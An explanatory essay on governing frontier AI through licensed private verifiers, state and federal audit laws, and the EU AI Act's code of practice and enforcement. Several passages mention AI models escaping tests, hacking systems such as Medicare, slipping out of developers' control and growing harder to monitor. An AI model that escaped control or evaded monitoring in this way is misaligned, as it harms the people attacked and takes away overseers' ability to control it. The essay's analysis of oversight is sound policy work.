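The companies planning the Standards Authority for Frontier AI would run it themselves. In another approach, outside private organisations with a government licence do the testing and compete for developers' business. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) sets out a detailed version. Ball was then a fellow at Fathom, a non-profit that later sponsored California's bill on such verifiers. He credits much of the idea to a 2023 paper by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic.

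### How Ball's scheme would work

A legislature sets up a commission of officials and outside experts. The commission licenses private verifiers that have the necessary technical skill and are independent of the AI industry. Each verifier publishes its own safety and security standard, certifies developers that meet it and audits them once a year. Developers decide whether to take part and which verifier to use. In return, the law protects a certified developer from tort claims (lawsuits over wrongful harm) when someone else misuses its model.

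In an imagined case, the scheme could run as follows:

1. Plumb, a firm founded by security researchers, applies for a licence. The commission examines its tests and staff, and makes the founders sell their shares in AI companies.
2. Plumb publishes its standard, which requires developers to watch for customers who use a model for hacking.
3. Alder, an AI developer, hires Plumb, passes the audit and receives a certificate.
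4. A criminal uses Alder's model to rob a bank's customers. They can sue the criminal but not Alder. They could have sued Alder if its model had escaped from an internal test and stolen the money itself, or if Alder had been grossly negligent.
5. At the next audit, Plumb finds that Alder has stopped monitoring its largest customers. It revokes the certificate, and victims of later misuse can sue Alder.

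If Plumb had noticed the problem and ignored it, the commission could have revoked Plumb's licence. All of Plumb's clients would then have lost their protection, including those that had followed the standard.

Ball offers this protection because he thinks courts are poorly suited to governing AI development. Judges and juries without expertise would write the first standards, and victims would tend to sue the richest company instead of the one most at fault. Only about half of the money awarded in American tort cases reaches the victims. He also compares developers to telephone and power companies, which generally aren't liable to the victims of crimes their customers commit. The comparison is imperfect because a developer can train its model to refuse to help with a crime, while a power company has no similar way to keep its electricity from being used in one.

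Protection from lawsuits gives a voluntary scheme something valuable to take away from members that cheat. The company in the earlier model gained 30 from membership, lost a further 10 by leaving and would have had to spend 40 on compliance, so it cheated. If the protection is worth another 60 to the company, losing its certificate would cost it 100. With an even chance of getting caught, its expected loss from cheating is 50, which is more than the cost of compliance, so it complies. But if its verifier catches only one breach in ten, the expected loss falls to 10 and it cheats again.

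Ball also considers weaker forms of protection. The law could limit protection to incidents that cause less than, for example, $500 million in property damage. Or it could create a rebuttable presumption, under which a court assumes that a certified developer took reasonable care unless the victim proves otherwise.

### What California enacted

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two related bills on 9 September 2026. One of them, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity, according to CIO Dive. It regulates auditors, so other laws and contracts have to determine which developers need an audit and who pays for it.

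Under SB 813, California can designate auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks as "independent verification organizations". The enacted text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to write the criteria for designation and the procedures for suspending or ending it. False statements in audit reports, conflicts of interest and poor cybersecurity could be reasons to end it. The agency must also convene working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

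Developers don't have to hire one of these verifiers. A developer that does can pay market rates, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. Each verifier must report every year to the agency and the legislature on its methods, governance and funding, but it doesn't have to tell them what it found at individual developers. SB 813 doesn't penalize a developer for failing an assessment or require it to publish the result.

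Earlier drafts of California's SB 813 would have offered more to participating developers. According to LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813*, certification under an early draft could have given developers a legal presumption in their favour. BillTrack50's *CA SB813* describes a 2025 version in which the Attorney General would designate private regulators for renewable three-year terms. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) shows that by January 2026 the bill proposed a state standards commission instead. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) describes the bill as it stood in June and the amendments its author accepted in July.

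| Version | Public body in charge | What an audit does in a lawsuit |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 draft | Attorney General | Certification could create a presumption in the developer's favour |
| June 2026 draft | A new seven-member commission | Nothing, though failing a standard would not by itself make a developer liable |
| July 2026 amendments | The same commission, with some members chosen differently | The court can consider the audit, but it doesn't decide the case |
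| Enacted law | Government Operations Agency | As in the July amendments |

California therefore kept the licensed verifiers but removed the main incentive Ball gave developers to use them. Careful developers may still want an audit to show to juries, customers or insurers, but careless ones have good reason to avoid one, because a victim's lawyer might obtain a bad report and use it in court. As a result, the law will probably attract the developers that least need checking and leave the riskiest unexamined. Researchers suspected the opposite pattern, adverse selection, in Responsible Care.

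Companies that signed the White House accord agreed to hire external auditors by the end of 2026, a year before California must finish its criteria.

### Compulsory audits in Illinois

The Assembly committee counted several attempts to require independent AI audits in California, none of which had become law by July 2026. Business groups had argued that AI auditing was "virtually non-existent" as a profession and had no settled standards. California responded by first deciding who is qualified to audit, while Illinois started by requiring audits.

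Illinois's SB 315 applies to large-model developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Each must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. From 2028, it must also hire a third party to audit its compliance every year. The developer must give the auditor all material reasonably necessary for the audit. The auditor must report whether the developer substantially complied, explain any serious departures, and assess the developer's internal controls, including whether senior staff have enough authority to carry out the framework. The lead auditor signs the report, which makes one person answerable for it.

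The state's Attorney General and its emergency management agency can read the reports, and the developer must publish a summary of the findings. The committee's account of the law mentions no automatic penalty for a bad report, so the consequences depend on what the Attorney General does with the findings and how customers react to the summary. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill.

As with certification in the chemical industry, a company with a modest framework can pass, because the audit mainly checks whether the company follows it. Auditors must also follow "generally accepted" standards, which hardly exist yet for AI. California's working groups could supply some of these standards, and Illinois auditors could adopt them without a new law.

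Legislators in other states have proposed their own versions. A New York State Senate bill would provide for outside verifiers to check whether large developers comply with their frameworks. Ohio has considered a bill closer to Ball's original proposal. Hadfield and Freedman, the head of Fathom, explain in *What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance* that under the Ohio bill, a developer would be presumed to have taken reasonable care if a licensed verifier had examined it. TechNet, a technology trade association, told the Assembly committee that such differences could leave developers with conflicting standards.

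### The federal FRONTIER Act

A bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would replace much of this. It would set two levels of outside checking, and which ones apply to a developer would depend on its revenue and AI spending over the previous three years.

| | Large developers | Very large developers |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | More than $50 million | More than $5 billion |
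| AI spending | At least $1 billion | At least $10 billion |
| Check | Annual compliance audit | Annual compliance audit, plus continuing assessment by a licensed verifier |
| Main question | Does the company follow its own framework? | Is the framework good enough, and does it work? |

For the very large companies, the bill defines "good enough" as safeguards that make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A catastrophe is a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. Weighing convenience for millions of users against a small chance of mass death requires political as well as technical judgement, so two honest verifiers could easily disagree.

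At least every six months, the verifier sends a report to the Commerce Department and the developer at the same time, so the developer cannot negotiate over a finished report before officials see it. The developer then has 14 days to explain how it will fix any problems, and the verifier has seven days to judge whether the plan is adequate. The assessments also cover models that the developer uses only internally.

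If the verifier thinks a catastrophe is imminent, it must tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary can suspend the model's development or use. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office, a provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, with renewal only on new findings. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day.

The bill's consequences are weaker for less urgent dangers. The government can seek up to $1 million a day from a developer that refuses to hire a verifier, denies it access or fails to respond to its report, but the bill sets no specific fine for rejecting a verifier's recommendation. Fathom (2026) welcomed the bill but asked for more powers to make companies fix problems before a catastrophe is imminent. This gap is serious because companies may have months to fix a weakness before it becomes an emergency.

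Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the bill on 23 July 2026 with four co-sponsors, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that a senior OpenAI executive endorsed the plan for outside reviews. The bill has not become law, and in September it was still with the House Energy and Commerce Committee, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and thought that Congress could combine the bill with others for a vote in December.

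If it did, it would override the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois where they cover the same duties. It could therefore end Illinois's audit requirement before the first audit takes place.

The schemes compare as follows.

| | Compulsory? | Who pays the verifier | Who can read the findings | What failing costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball's scheme | No | Developer | The verifier and, if it investigates, the commission | Loss of protection from misuse lawsuits |
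| California's SB 813 | No | Developer | The developer decides | No penalty under SB 813 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Yes | Developer | State officials, while the public sees a summary | No automatic penalty, but officials can act on the report |
| FRONTIER Act (proposed) | Yes | Developer | Federal officials, while the public sees a redacted version | Suspension of the model if a catastrophe is imminent |

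### Will developers choose the most lenient verifier?

Developers would choose and pay their own verifiers in all four schemes. California bars payments that depend on the result, and the federal bill does the same for annual compliance audits. But a verifier would still have a reason to report favourably if it expects a satisfied client to hire it again the next year.

A lenient verifier could leave the public worse off than no verifier if certification protects developers from lawsuits. Suppose $40 million of safeguards would cut a developer's expected misuse lawsuit costs from $60 million to $10 million. Without legal protection, the developer saves $10 million overall by adding the safeguards. If a lenient verifier certifies it without them, it saves $40 million by leaving them out, and the victims of misuse bear the cost. California avoided this danger by dropping the protection, but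 that also removed the incentive for developers to take part.

The standard warning about private verifiers comes from credit ratings. Before the financial crisis of 2008, banks bundled home loans into securities and paid agencies to rate them. A bank that disliked one agency's preliminary rating could take its business to another. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that in 2006 Moody's gave its top rating to 30 mortgage-related securities every working day. Agencies later downgraded 83 per cent of the securities that Moody's had rated that highly during the year. The ratings failed partly because the agencies were lenient and partly because they had underestimated how far house prices could fall nationwide. An AI verifier could also be both lenient and mistaken, and commercial pressure could make it slower to question a popular test.

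An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat provides better evidence because it separated auditors' incentives from their abilities. Gujarat required certain factories to hire a private auditor every year to measure their pollution and report to the state regulator. In a two-year trial with the regulator, published in 2013, the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan randomly selected 233 of 473 plants for a new system. The other 240 continued to choose and pay their own auditors.

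The new system changed several things:

- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee.
- Independent engineers revisited some of the plants to repeat the measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their reports were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (fine soot and dust), but the repeat measurements showed that 59 per cent did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. Auditors in the new system were about 80 per cent less likely to report a plant as compliant when it wasn't. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so lack of skill can't explain the difference.

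Plants in the new system also reduced their pollution by about 0.2 standard deviations. The dirtiest plants made most of the reductions, probably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for them. Honest reports therefore seem to have helped reduce pollution because the regulator was ready to act on them.

The trial introduced the changes as a package, so it can't show exactly how much each one contributed. It also had an advantage over AI audits, because two engineers can measure emissions from the same chimney and expect similar numbers, while no comparable instrument measures the chance that a model will help someone build a weapon. Assigning auditors at random would also do little if only two or three firms had the skill to examine a frontier model.

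Central payment would be easier to copy. The Assembly committee notes that Anthropic's June 2026 policy proposals included pooled funding to keep evaluators financially independent of any one developer. The FRONTIER Act would already charge large developers fees to fund a federal registry. Congress could add the cost of verification to those fees and have the Commerce Department pay the verifiers. Neither the state laws nor the federal bill provides for central payment.

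### Checking the verifiers

Supporters of licensed verifiers accept that an unregulated market could fail, and they rely mainly on the government's power to withdraw a licence as a safeguard. Ball hopes that developers will avoid a lax verifier because, if one client causes a disaster, all the verifier's other clients could lose their protection. The FRONTIER Act requires the government to revoke a verifier's licence if the models it approved turn out not to be safe enough, unless the verifier had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix.

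This threat may be too remote to change what developers do. Suppose that a lenient verifier saves a developer $20 million a year, and that the developer would lose one year's protection, worth $60 million, if the verifier's licence were revoked. The lenient verifier is cheaper unless the chance of revocation is more than one in three each year. Disasters are also rare. If a verifier's clients together have a 1 per cent chance of causing one each year, the verifier has about a 90 per cent chance of lasting ten years without one.

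The government may also hesitate to use its power of revocation once several large developers depend on the same verifier. The largest credit rating agencies kept their official recognition after 2008, when much of the financial system relied on them. Ball admits that revocation is a blunt instrument and thinks the commission will therefore use it only for serious misconduct. Threats of smaller penalties would be more believable, as in Ayres and Braithwaite's pyramid. In 2015, for example, the SEC barred Standard & Poor's for a year from rating one type of commercial mortgage security but let it continue its other work. California's law allows suspension as well as termination.

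Auditing the verifiers would help more, since the government wouldn't have to wait for a disaster. Ball's commission would periodically audit every verifier before renewing its licence. Under the FRONTIER Act, officials could order an extra assessment at any time to reproduce a verifier's findings, much as engineers repeated the measurements in Gujarat. If officials did this at random, a verifier couldn't count on a lenient report going unnoticed. Officials would need their own experts or a second verifier without ties to the first.

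These checks are especially important because the FRONTIER Act would protect verifiers from almost all lawsuits over catastrophes. A victim would have to prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. Without some protection, few firms might be willing to assess a model that could cause billions of dollars of damage. But a merely careless verifier would face little risk of liability, so most of the pressure to be careful would have to come from the Commerce Department.

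The federal bill would require very large developers to publish each assessment, which could let outsiders do some of the checking. Developers could make redactions to protect trade secrets and security, and officials could challenge redactions that went too far. The Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes for Congress, would report every year on whether the verifiers were independent and whether there were enough of them to compete.

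Published reports will be hard to compare if every verifier uses its own tests. A reader who sees that all of Plumb's clients passed can't tell whether Plumb attracts careful developers or has easy standards. Licensing authorities could require every verifier to run a small set of common tests alongside its own. King and Lenox were able to compare chemical companies because the companies reported under common rules.

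## The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI

The European Union legally requires many of the safety practices that developers of frontier models have promised voluntarily elsewhere. The AI Act, passed in 2024, requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to test them, reduce the risk of large-scale harm, keep the models secure and report serious incidents. A code of practice from July 2025 details how companies can meet these duties. Signing the code is voluntary, but the duties apply to every developer that offers such a model in the EU.

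### How the Act and the code fit together

The Act's strictest rules cover models that pose "systemic risk". The law presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. The Act sets out developers' duties in only a few lines. For example, it requires them to evaluate their models with up-to-date methods, but doesn't specify which tests to run or when a result is bad enough to withhold a model from release. The code fills in much of this detail.

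According to the European Commission's *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), enforcement against signatories will focus on whether they follow the code. Signatories should also have less paperwork and more legal certainty than companies that prove compliance in other ways.

The code's safety chapter, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), states that following the code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act. Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General Purpose AI* points out that the code creates no legal duties of its own. A company that doesn't sign can comply by other means, but it has to show the Commission that they are good enough. The Commission's guidelines suggest that the company do this by comparing its measures with those in the code.

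Unlike a member of a voluntary network, a signatory can't escape a fine by resigning, because the fine comes from the Act and applies equally to companies outside the code. A signatory that left would lose only the easier treatment, but it would gain little, since it would still have to do most of the same testing.

The Act also created a regulatory threat by allowing the Commission to write common rules itself if no adequate code was ready by August 2025.

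### Independent chairs and a separate channel for developers

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, began the drafting in September 2024 with an online meeting of nearly 1,000 participants. It had appointed 13 independent experts to chair the working groups. Nine of them led the safety and security chapter, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament. More than 1,000 participants eventually contributed, according to Portugal Global's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). They included model developers, small companies, academics, copyright holders and campaign groups.

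The experts wrote three drafts before the final version, which came out about two months late. Participants could comment in writing on each draft and attend working group meetings. They had less than three weeks, until 30 March 2025, to respond to the European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025).

Model developers also had their own workshops with the chairs, on the grounds that they would have to follow the code. In April 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that campaign against corporate lobbying, complained that this gave large technology companies privileged access. They said most other participants had little chance to discuss the text and could mainly submit questions online and vote on which ones the chairs should answer.

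Campaigners also objected to changes in the drafts. The second draft had listed large-scale illegal discrimination among the risks that every signatory must assess, but the third moved it to a list of risks to consider. Several members of the European Parliament who had helped to negotiate the Act protested. The final version tells signatories to consider discrimination and threats to democracy when they look for risks, but requires all of them to assess only four other risks.

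Industry complained that the code was too strict. Meta argued that it created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. Google signed it but warned that the Act and the code could slow AI development in Europe.

The developers had some power over the chairs, who needed their technical knowledge and whose code would have achieved little if nobody signed it. But unlike the utilities that vote on NERC's grid standards, the developers had no vote on the text. A developer could at most refuse to sign, and the Act would still have applied to it.

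### One model's path through the safety chapter

Suppose that Birch, an imaginary developer, has signed the code and wants to sell a new model in Europe. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the rules it would have to follow:

1. Birch writes a safety framework, which explains how it will assess risks and what safeguards it will add as its models become more capable. It must finish the framework at least two weeks before the release and give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of approving it.
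2. It assesses four compulsory risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It must also look for other risks specific to its model.
3. It tests the model and estimates how likely and how severe each kind of harm would be. Some tests must be open-ended, to find behaviour that nobody expected.
4. It compares the results with measurable thresholds, called tiers. One tier for hacking might be the ability to break into a well-defended company without human help. Birch has to leave a safety margin, because its tests may understate what the model can do.
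5. If the risk is unacceptable, Birch can't proceed. It has to hold back or restrict the model, add safeguards and assess the risks again.
6. It brings in outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or Birch has searched properly and found nobody qualified.
7. By the day of release, it sends the AI Office a report on the model. The report justifies the decision to release it and includes all the relevant test results, with at least five randomly chosen examples from each test.

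After the release, Birch must also give an adequate number of independent researchers free access to the model, including a version with the fewest safeguards. It normally can't delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days, and it can't retaliate against researchers who follow the code's rules of conduct. Birch must update the report for its most capable models at least every six months, unless little has changed or a better model is about to replace them.

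How long a developer has to file a first report on an incident depends on the harm. The period starts when the developer learns that its model was involved.

| Harm | Deadline for first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

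The developer then provides updates at least every four weeks until the case is resolved, and files a final report within 60 days of resolving it. OpenAI disclosed the Medicare intrusion the month after discovering it. In a similar European case, a signatory would normally have five days to report it.

Such deadlines could discourage companies from looking for incidents. The code helps counter this by requiring signatories to monitor their models, make it easier for users and others to report problems, and check sources such as police reports and incident databases. A signatory that deliberately avoided learning about incidents would be breaking the code.

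### How much the safety chapter demands

Birch chooses its own thresholds, as companies did under the Seoul commitments, but it has to justify them to a regulator that can read the whole framework. This is close to the enforced self-regulation that Ayres and Braithwaite proposed. One difference is that the AI Office doesn't have to approve the framework before Birch applies it. The model report may arrive on the day of the release, or up to 15 business days later if Birch files an interim version first, so officials may still be reading it while customers are using the model.

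The rule against proceeding with an unacceptable risk applies even when competitors are close behind. Anthropic signed the code in 2025, and its commitment under the code didn't change when it dropped its own promise, in February 2026, to pause even if competitors were close behind. But each signatory decides what counts as acceptable, so a company under pressure could loosen its thresholds instead of openly breaking the rule. It would then have to explain the change to the AI Office.

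Much of the chapter was already familiar to the leading developers. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared the third draft with companies' public policies. For most of the safety measures, it found related passages in documents from at least five companies. This overlap makes it easier for a company to sign, but the code may also change such a company's plans less than its length suggests. However, the comparison covers only what companies had written, and keeping a written promise takes more work once a regulator can ask for evidence.

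### Who signed and what refusal has cost

Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) reported 26 early signatories in August 2025. In September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 companies that had signed the whole code. It is unclear whether the others withdrew or turned out not to need the code.

| Position | Companies |
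|---|---|
| Signed the whole code | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Mistral AI, Cohere, IBM and 13 others |
| Signed only the safety and security chapter | xAI |
| Publicly refused | Meta |
| Not on the list | Major Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba |

The full signatories include five of the six members of the Frontier Model Forum. xAI rejected the chapters on transparency and copyright, so it has to show by other means that it meets the Act's requirements in those areas.

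Refusing to sign has had few visible consequences for Meta so far. It does not get the lighter paperwork available to signatories, and it may face more questions because the Commission knows less about what it does. But the Commission has announced no penalty against Meta under the AI Act. Officials do not disclose the names of most companies they question, so outsiders cannot tell whether Meta gets more requests than signatories do.

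xAI's partial signature is also hard to connect with any penalty. In January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation into its sister company X, after sexually explicit manipulated images made with xAI's chatbot Grok appeared on the platform. But Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) notes that the investigation falls under a different law, the Digital Services Act. It would have been possible even if xAI had signed every chapter.

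### The Commission's powers since August 2026

The Act's duties for new models began on 2 August 2025, but for the first year the Commission couldn't punish anyone for breaking them. Developers of models that were already on the market have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to EUbusiness.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate models itself, order a developer to reduce a risk, and have a model restricted or withdrawn from the market. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, as Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains. That maximum is €15 million for a company with a turnover of €100 million, and about $6 billion for Meta, whose revenue in 2025 was about $200 billion.

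Such a large maximum deters companies only if they think the Commission might use it. Suppose a developer with a turnover of €20 billion could save €100 million by leaving out a safeguard. It risks a fine of up to €600 million, so it does better to comply if the chance of the maximum fine is more than one in six. If it expects to pay only a tenth of the maximum, or €60 million, it saves money by leaving the safeguard out even if it is certain to get caught, unless the Commission also makes it add the safeguard.

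The chance that the AI Office catches a violation depends partly on its staffing. Before the new powers took effect, only 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety (Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office work on*). The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter had recommended 100 for the safety unit and 200 for enforcing the whole Act. They had also assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have to follow the strictest rules. That would give the office about three to eight safety staff per company, which may be enough to read reports carefully but probably not to repeat many of the tests. Estimates suggest that hundreds of models could exceed the Act's computing threshold within a few years, so the experts asked the Commission to update the threshold.

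Outsiders can make up for some of this shortage. The European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) describes a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts and a wider Advisory Forum. The panel can formally alert the AI Office to a dangerous model. According to the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), the office has also opened confidential channels for complaints, whistleblowers at AI companies, and businesses that build products on other companies' models. The Frontier Model Forum has no equivalent of the panel or these channels.

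Campaigners wanted the Commission to use its powers early. In *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026), Chloé Touzet of the non-profit SaferAI predicted that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years. The Commission also had a political reason for caution, because President Trump had threatened retaliation after it announced an €890 million fine against Google under another law.

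### The first requests for information

The AI Office sent its first formal requests in late August 2026. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, gives the date as 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. The requests fell into two groups:

- Some developers of the most advanced models had to answer questions about safety, security, outside evaluation and how they monitor models in use.
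- More than 30 companies had to explain how they followed the rules on copyright and training data. None of them had published the required summary of its training data or taken part in informal talks with the office.

The second group suggests that refusing to talk to the regulator attracts attention whether or not a company has signed the code. A company can also face a fine for giving incorrect or misleading answers to the Commission's requests, whereas companies could ignore requests from journalists and researchers about the White House commitments.

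OpenAI and Anthropic were among the companies that received requests, according to Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Constantin's *'AI must remain under human direction'* (2026) adds that both had already voluntarily handed over documents about their summer hacking incidents, but the AI Office considered the documents insufficient. The Commission hadn't named the recipients at that point. Both companies were investigated despite being full signatories.

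The companies had also told the Commission about the incidents before the public learned of them, officials said in The Indian Express's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The Commission was days away from gaining the power to issue fines. The Australian government had no prospect of gaining such a power when OpenAI discovered the Medicare intrusion, and it was unhappy with how OpenAI disclosed the intrusion. Two incidents are too few to show that the law made the difference, and the companies may have had better contacts in Brussels.

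In October the Commission's Scientific Panel held a special meeting on incidents in which developers had lost control of their models. By late November the Commission had sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission asked how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had since changed. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. As of early December, there had been no public report of a fine, a compulsory evaluation or an order to withdraw a model under these rules.

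This was a slow start for people who wanted quick penalties, but a regulator needs evidence before it can impose a fine that courts will uphold. The rules on how the Commission evaluates models and conducts cases that may lead to fines had been in force only since 10 August.

An open letter from campaign groups, researchers and two members of the European Parliament, summarised by Uuk, called for faster action and for the EU to be able to check companies' claims about computing power and test results. The signatories argued that the strictest duties rely on what companies report about themselves. The code already entitles the AI Office to more examples from a company's tests on request. But if the company ran a test badly, an honest sample of the results could still be misleading, so officials would sometimes need to run their own tests.

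### Whether the law covers a model that escapes during testing

The investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic may depend on whether a legal exemption applies. The Act doesn't apply to research, testing or development before a company puts a model on the market. Lawyers have argued, publicly or to Constantin's outlet, that the Act therefore doesn't cover incidents during testing.

 The exemption is harder to invoke if the model was already on sale when it escaped.

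The Commission can reply that developers of the riskiest models must manage risks throughout a model's life. Signatories of the code have explicitly accepted that this includes development before release. But the code creates no new duties, so it can't extend the Act's scope. If the companies' reading is right, a model that breaks out of a laboratory and attacks a European hospital could fall outside the AI Act because nobody had sold it yet. Other laws, such as those on computer crime or negligence, might still apply.

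### The developers' push for industry-led rules

Days after the first requests went out, Borak (2026) reported in *Developers push for industry-led EU safety rules for frontier AI* that Google DeepMind and Anthropic wanted industry to have a greater role in setting safety standards, and more coordination on the pace of development. The companies argued that industry practices could change quickly alongside government oversight and prevent a "race to the bottom".

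Concerns about the code's speed have some merit. It took about nine months to write, and the experts who led the work on the safety chapter suggested reviewing the code regularly, for example every two years. Developers replace their best models much more often than that. The experts also wanted a procedure for emergency updates, but only for very rare cases.

Industry already has considerable influence over what the code requires. The code defines "best practice" as whatever developers of the riskiest models accept as the best way to manage risks, so their opinions can raise or lower the standard. The code often requires the "state of the art", which it defines as going beyond best practice, and this limits how far the companies can lower the standard together. Signatories also meet in a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to discuss how to apply the code consistently.

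Industry-led rules would therefore mainly change who writes the text. If developers drafted the technical details and the Commission could reject them, the arrangement would resemble NERC's and might work faster than the present one. If the Commission had to accept whatever the developers agreed on, companies under investigation could help set the standard for judging their own past conduct. Coordination on pace would also raise problems under EU competition law, which prohibits agreements that restrict competition unless they bring benefits that consumers share and meet other strict conditions.

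### What it cost X to leave the disinformation code

A large company has already withdrawn from one of the EU's codes, the voluntary code on disinformation. Facebook, Google and Twitter were among the first to sign it in 2018. A stricter version followed in 2022, and its 34 initial signatories promised, among other things, to stop paying people who spread false stories, label political advertising and give researchers access to data.

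In February 2023 the platforms published their first reports under the new version, and the Commission criticised Twitter's as inadequate. Twitter, which Elon Musk had bought the previous autumn and would soon rename X, left the code in May. The commissioner Thierry Breton warned the company that its obligations remained.

He meant the Digital Services Act, which from August 2023 required very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks they pose to society, whether or not they had signed the code. The act's preamble lets the Commission consider a platform's unexplained refusal to join such a code when deciding whether the platform has broken the law. A company could therefore leave the code legally, but doing so could weaken its defence.

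The Commission opened a formal case against X in December 2023 and fined it €120 million in December 2025, for three breaches:

- X let anyone pay for a blue tick that users could mistake for proof of identity.
- Its public database of advertisements was not transparent enough.
- It didn't give researchers proper access to public data.

Leaving the code was not one of these. The last two overlap with promises in the code, but the law imposed those duties on every very large platform. The case also covered how X handled manipulated information, the subject closest to the code, but the 2025 decision left that part unresolved.

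Leaving the code may have harmed X indirectly by making officials more suspicious of it. But the Commission also opened cases against Meta and TikTok, which had stayed in the code, so staying offered no immunity. On the day the Commission fined X, it accepted TikTok's legally binding commitments to improve its own database of advertisements and did not fine the company. TikTok seems to have benefited from fixing the problem, which a company could do without belonging to the code.

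In the earlier model's terms, the exit cost was close to zero, and the penalty came from a law that X could escape only by giving up its European users.

The disinformation code's later history is less reassuring. In February 2025 the Commission agreed to bring the code under the Digital Services Act from July. From then on, the annual independent audits required by the Act covered the commitments each platform had signed, which gave companies a reason to drop commitments before the change. In January 2025 Google told the Commission that it would withdraw from the code's commitments on fact-checking, and other platforms also reduced their commitments.

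A stricter version of the AI code could have the same effect if it added checks only for signatories. Companies could withdraw, or commit to only one chapter, as xAI did. The Commission can reduce this risk by asking non-signatories for equally good evidence, so that companies can't avoid the work by leaving the code.

The case against X also took two years from opening to fine. If the first case under the AI Act takes as long, the developer may have replaced the model several times before it pays anything. For a dangerous model, the Commission's power to restrict or withdraw it will matter more than the fine, provided that officials are willing to use that power on a product many European businesses rely on.
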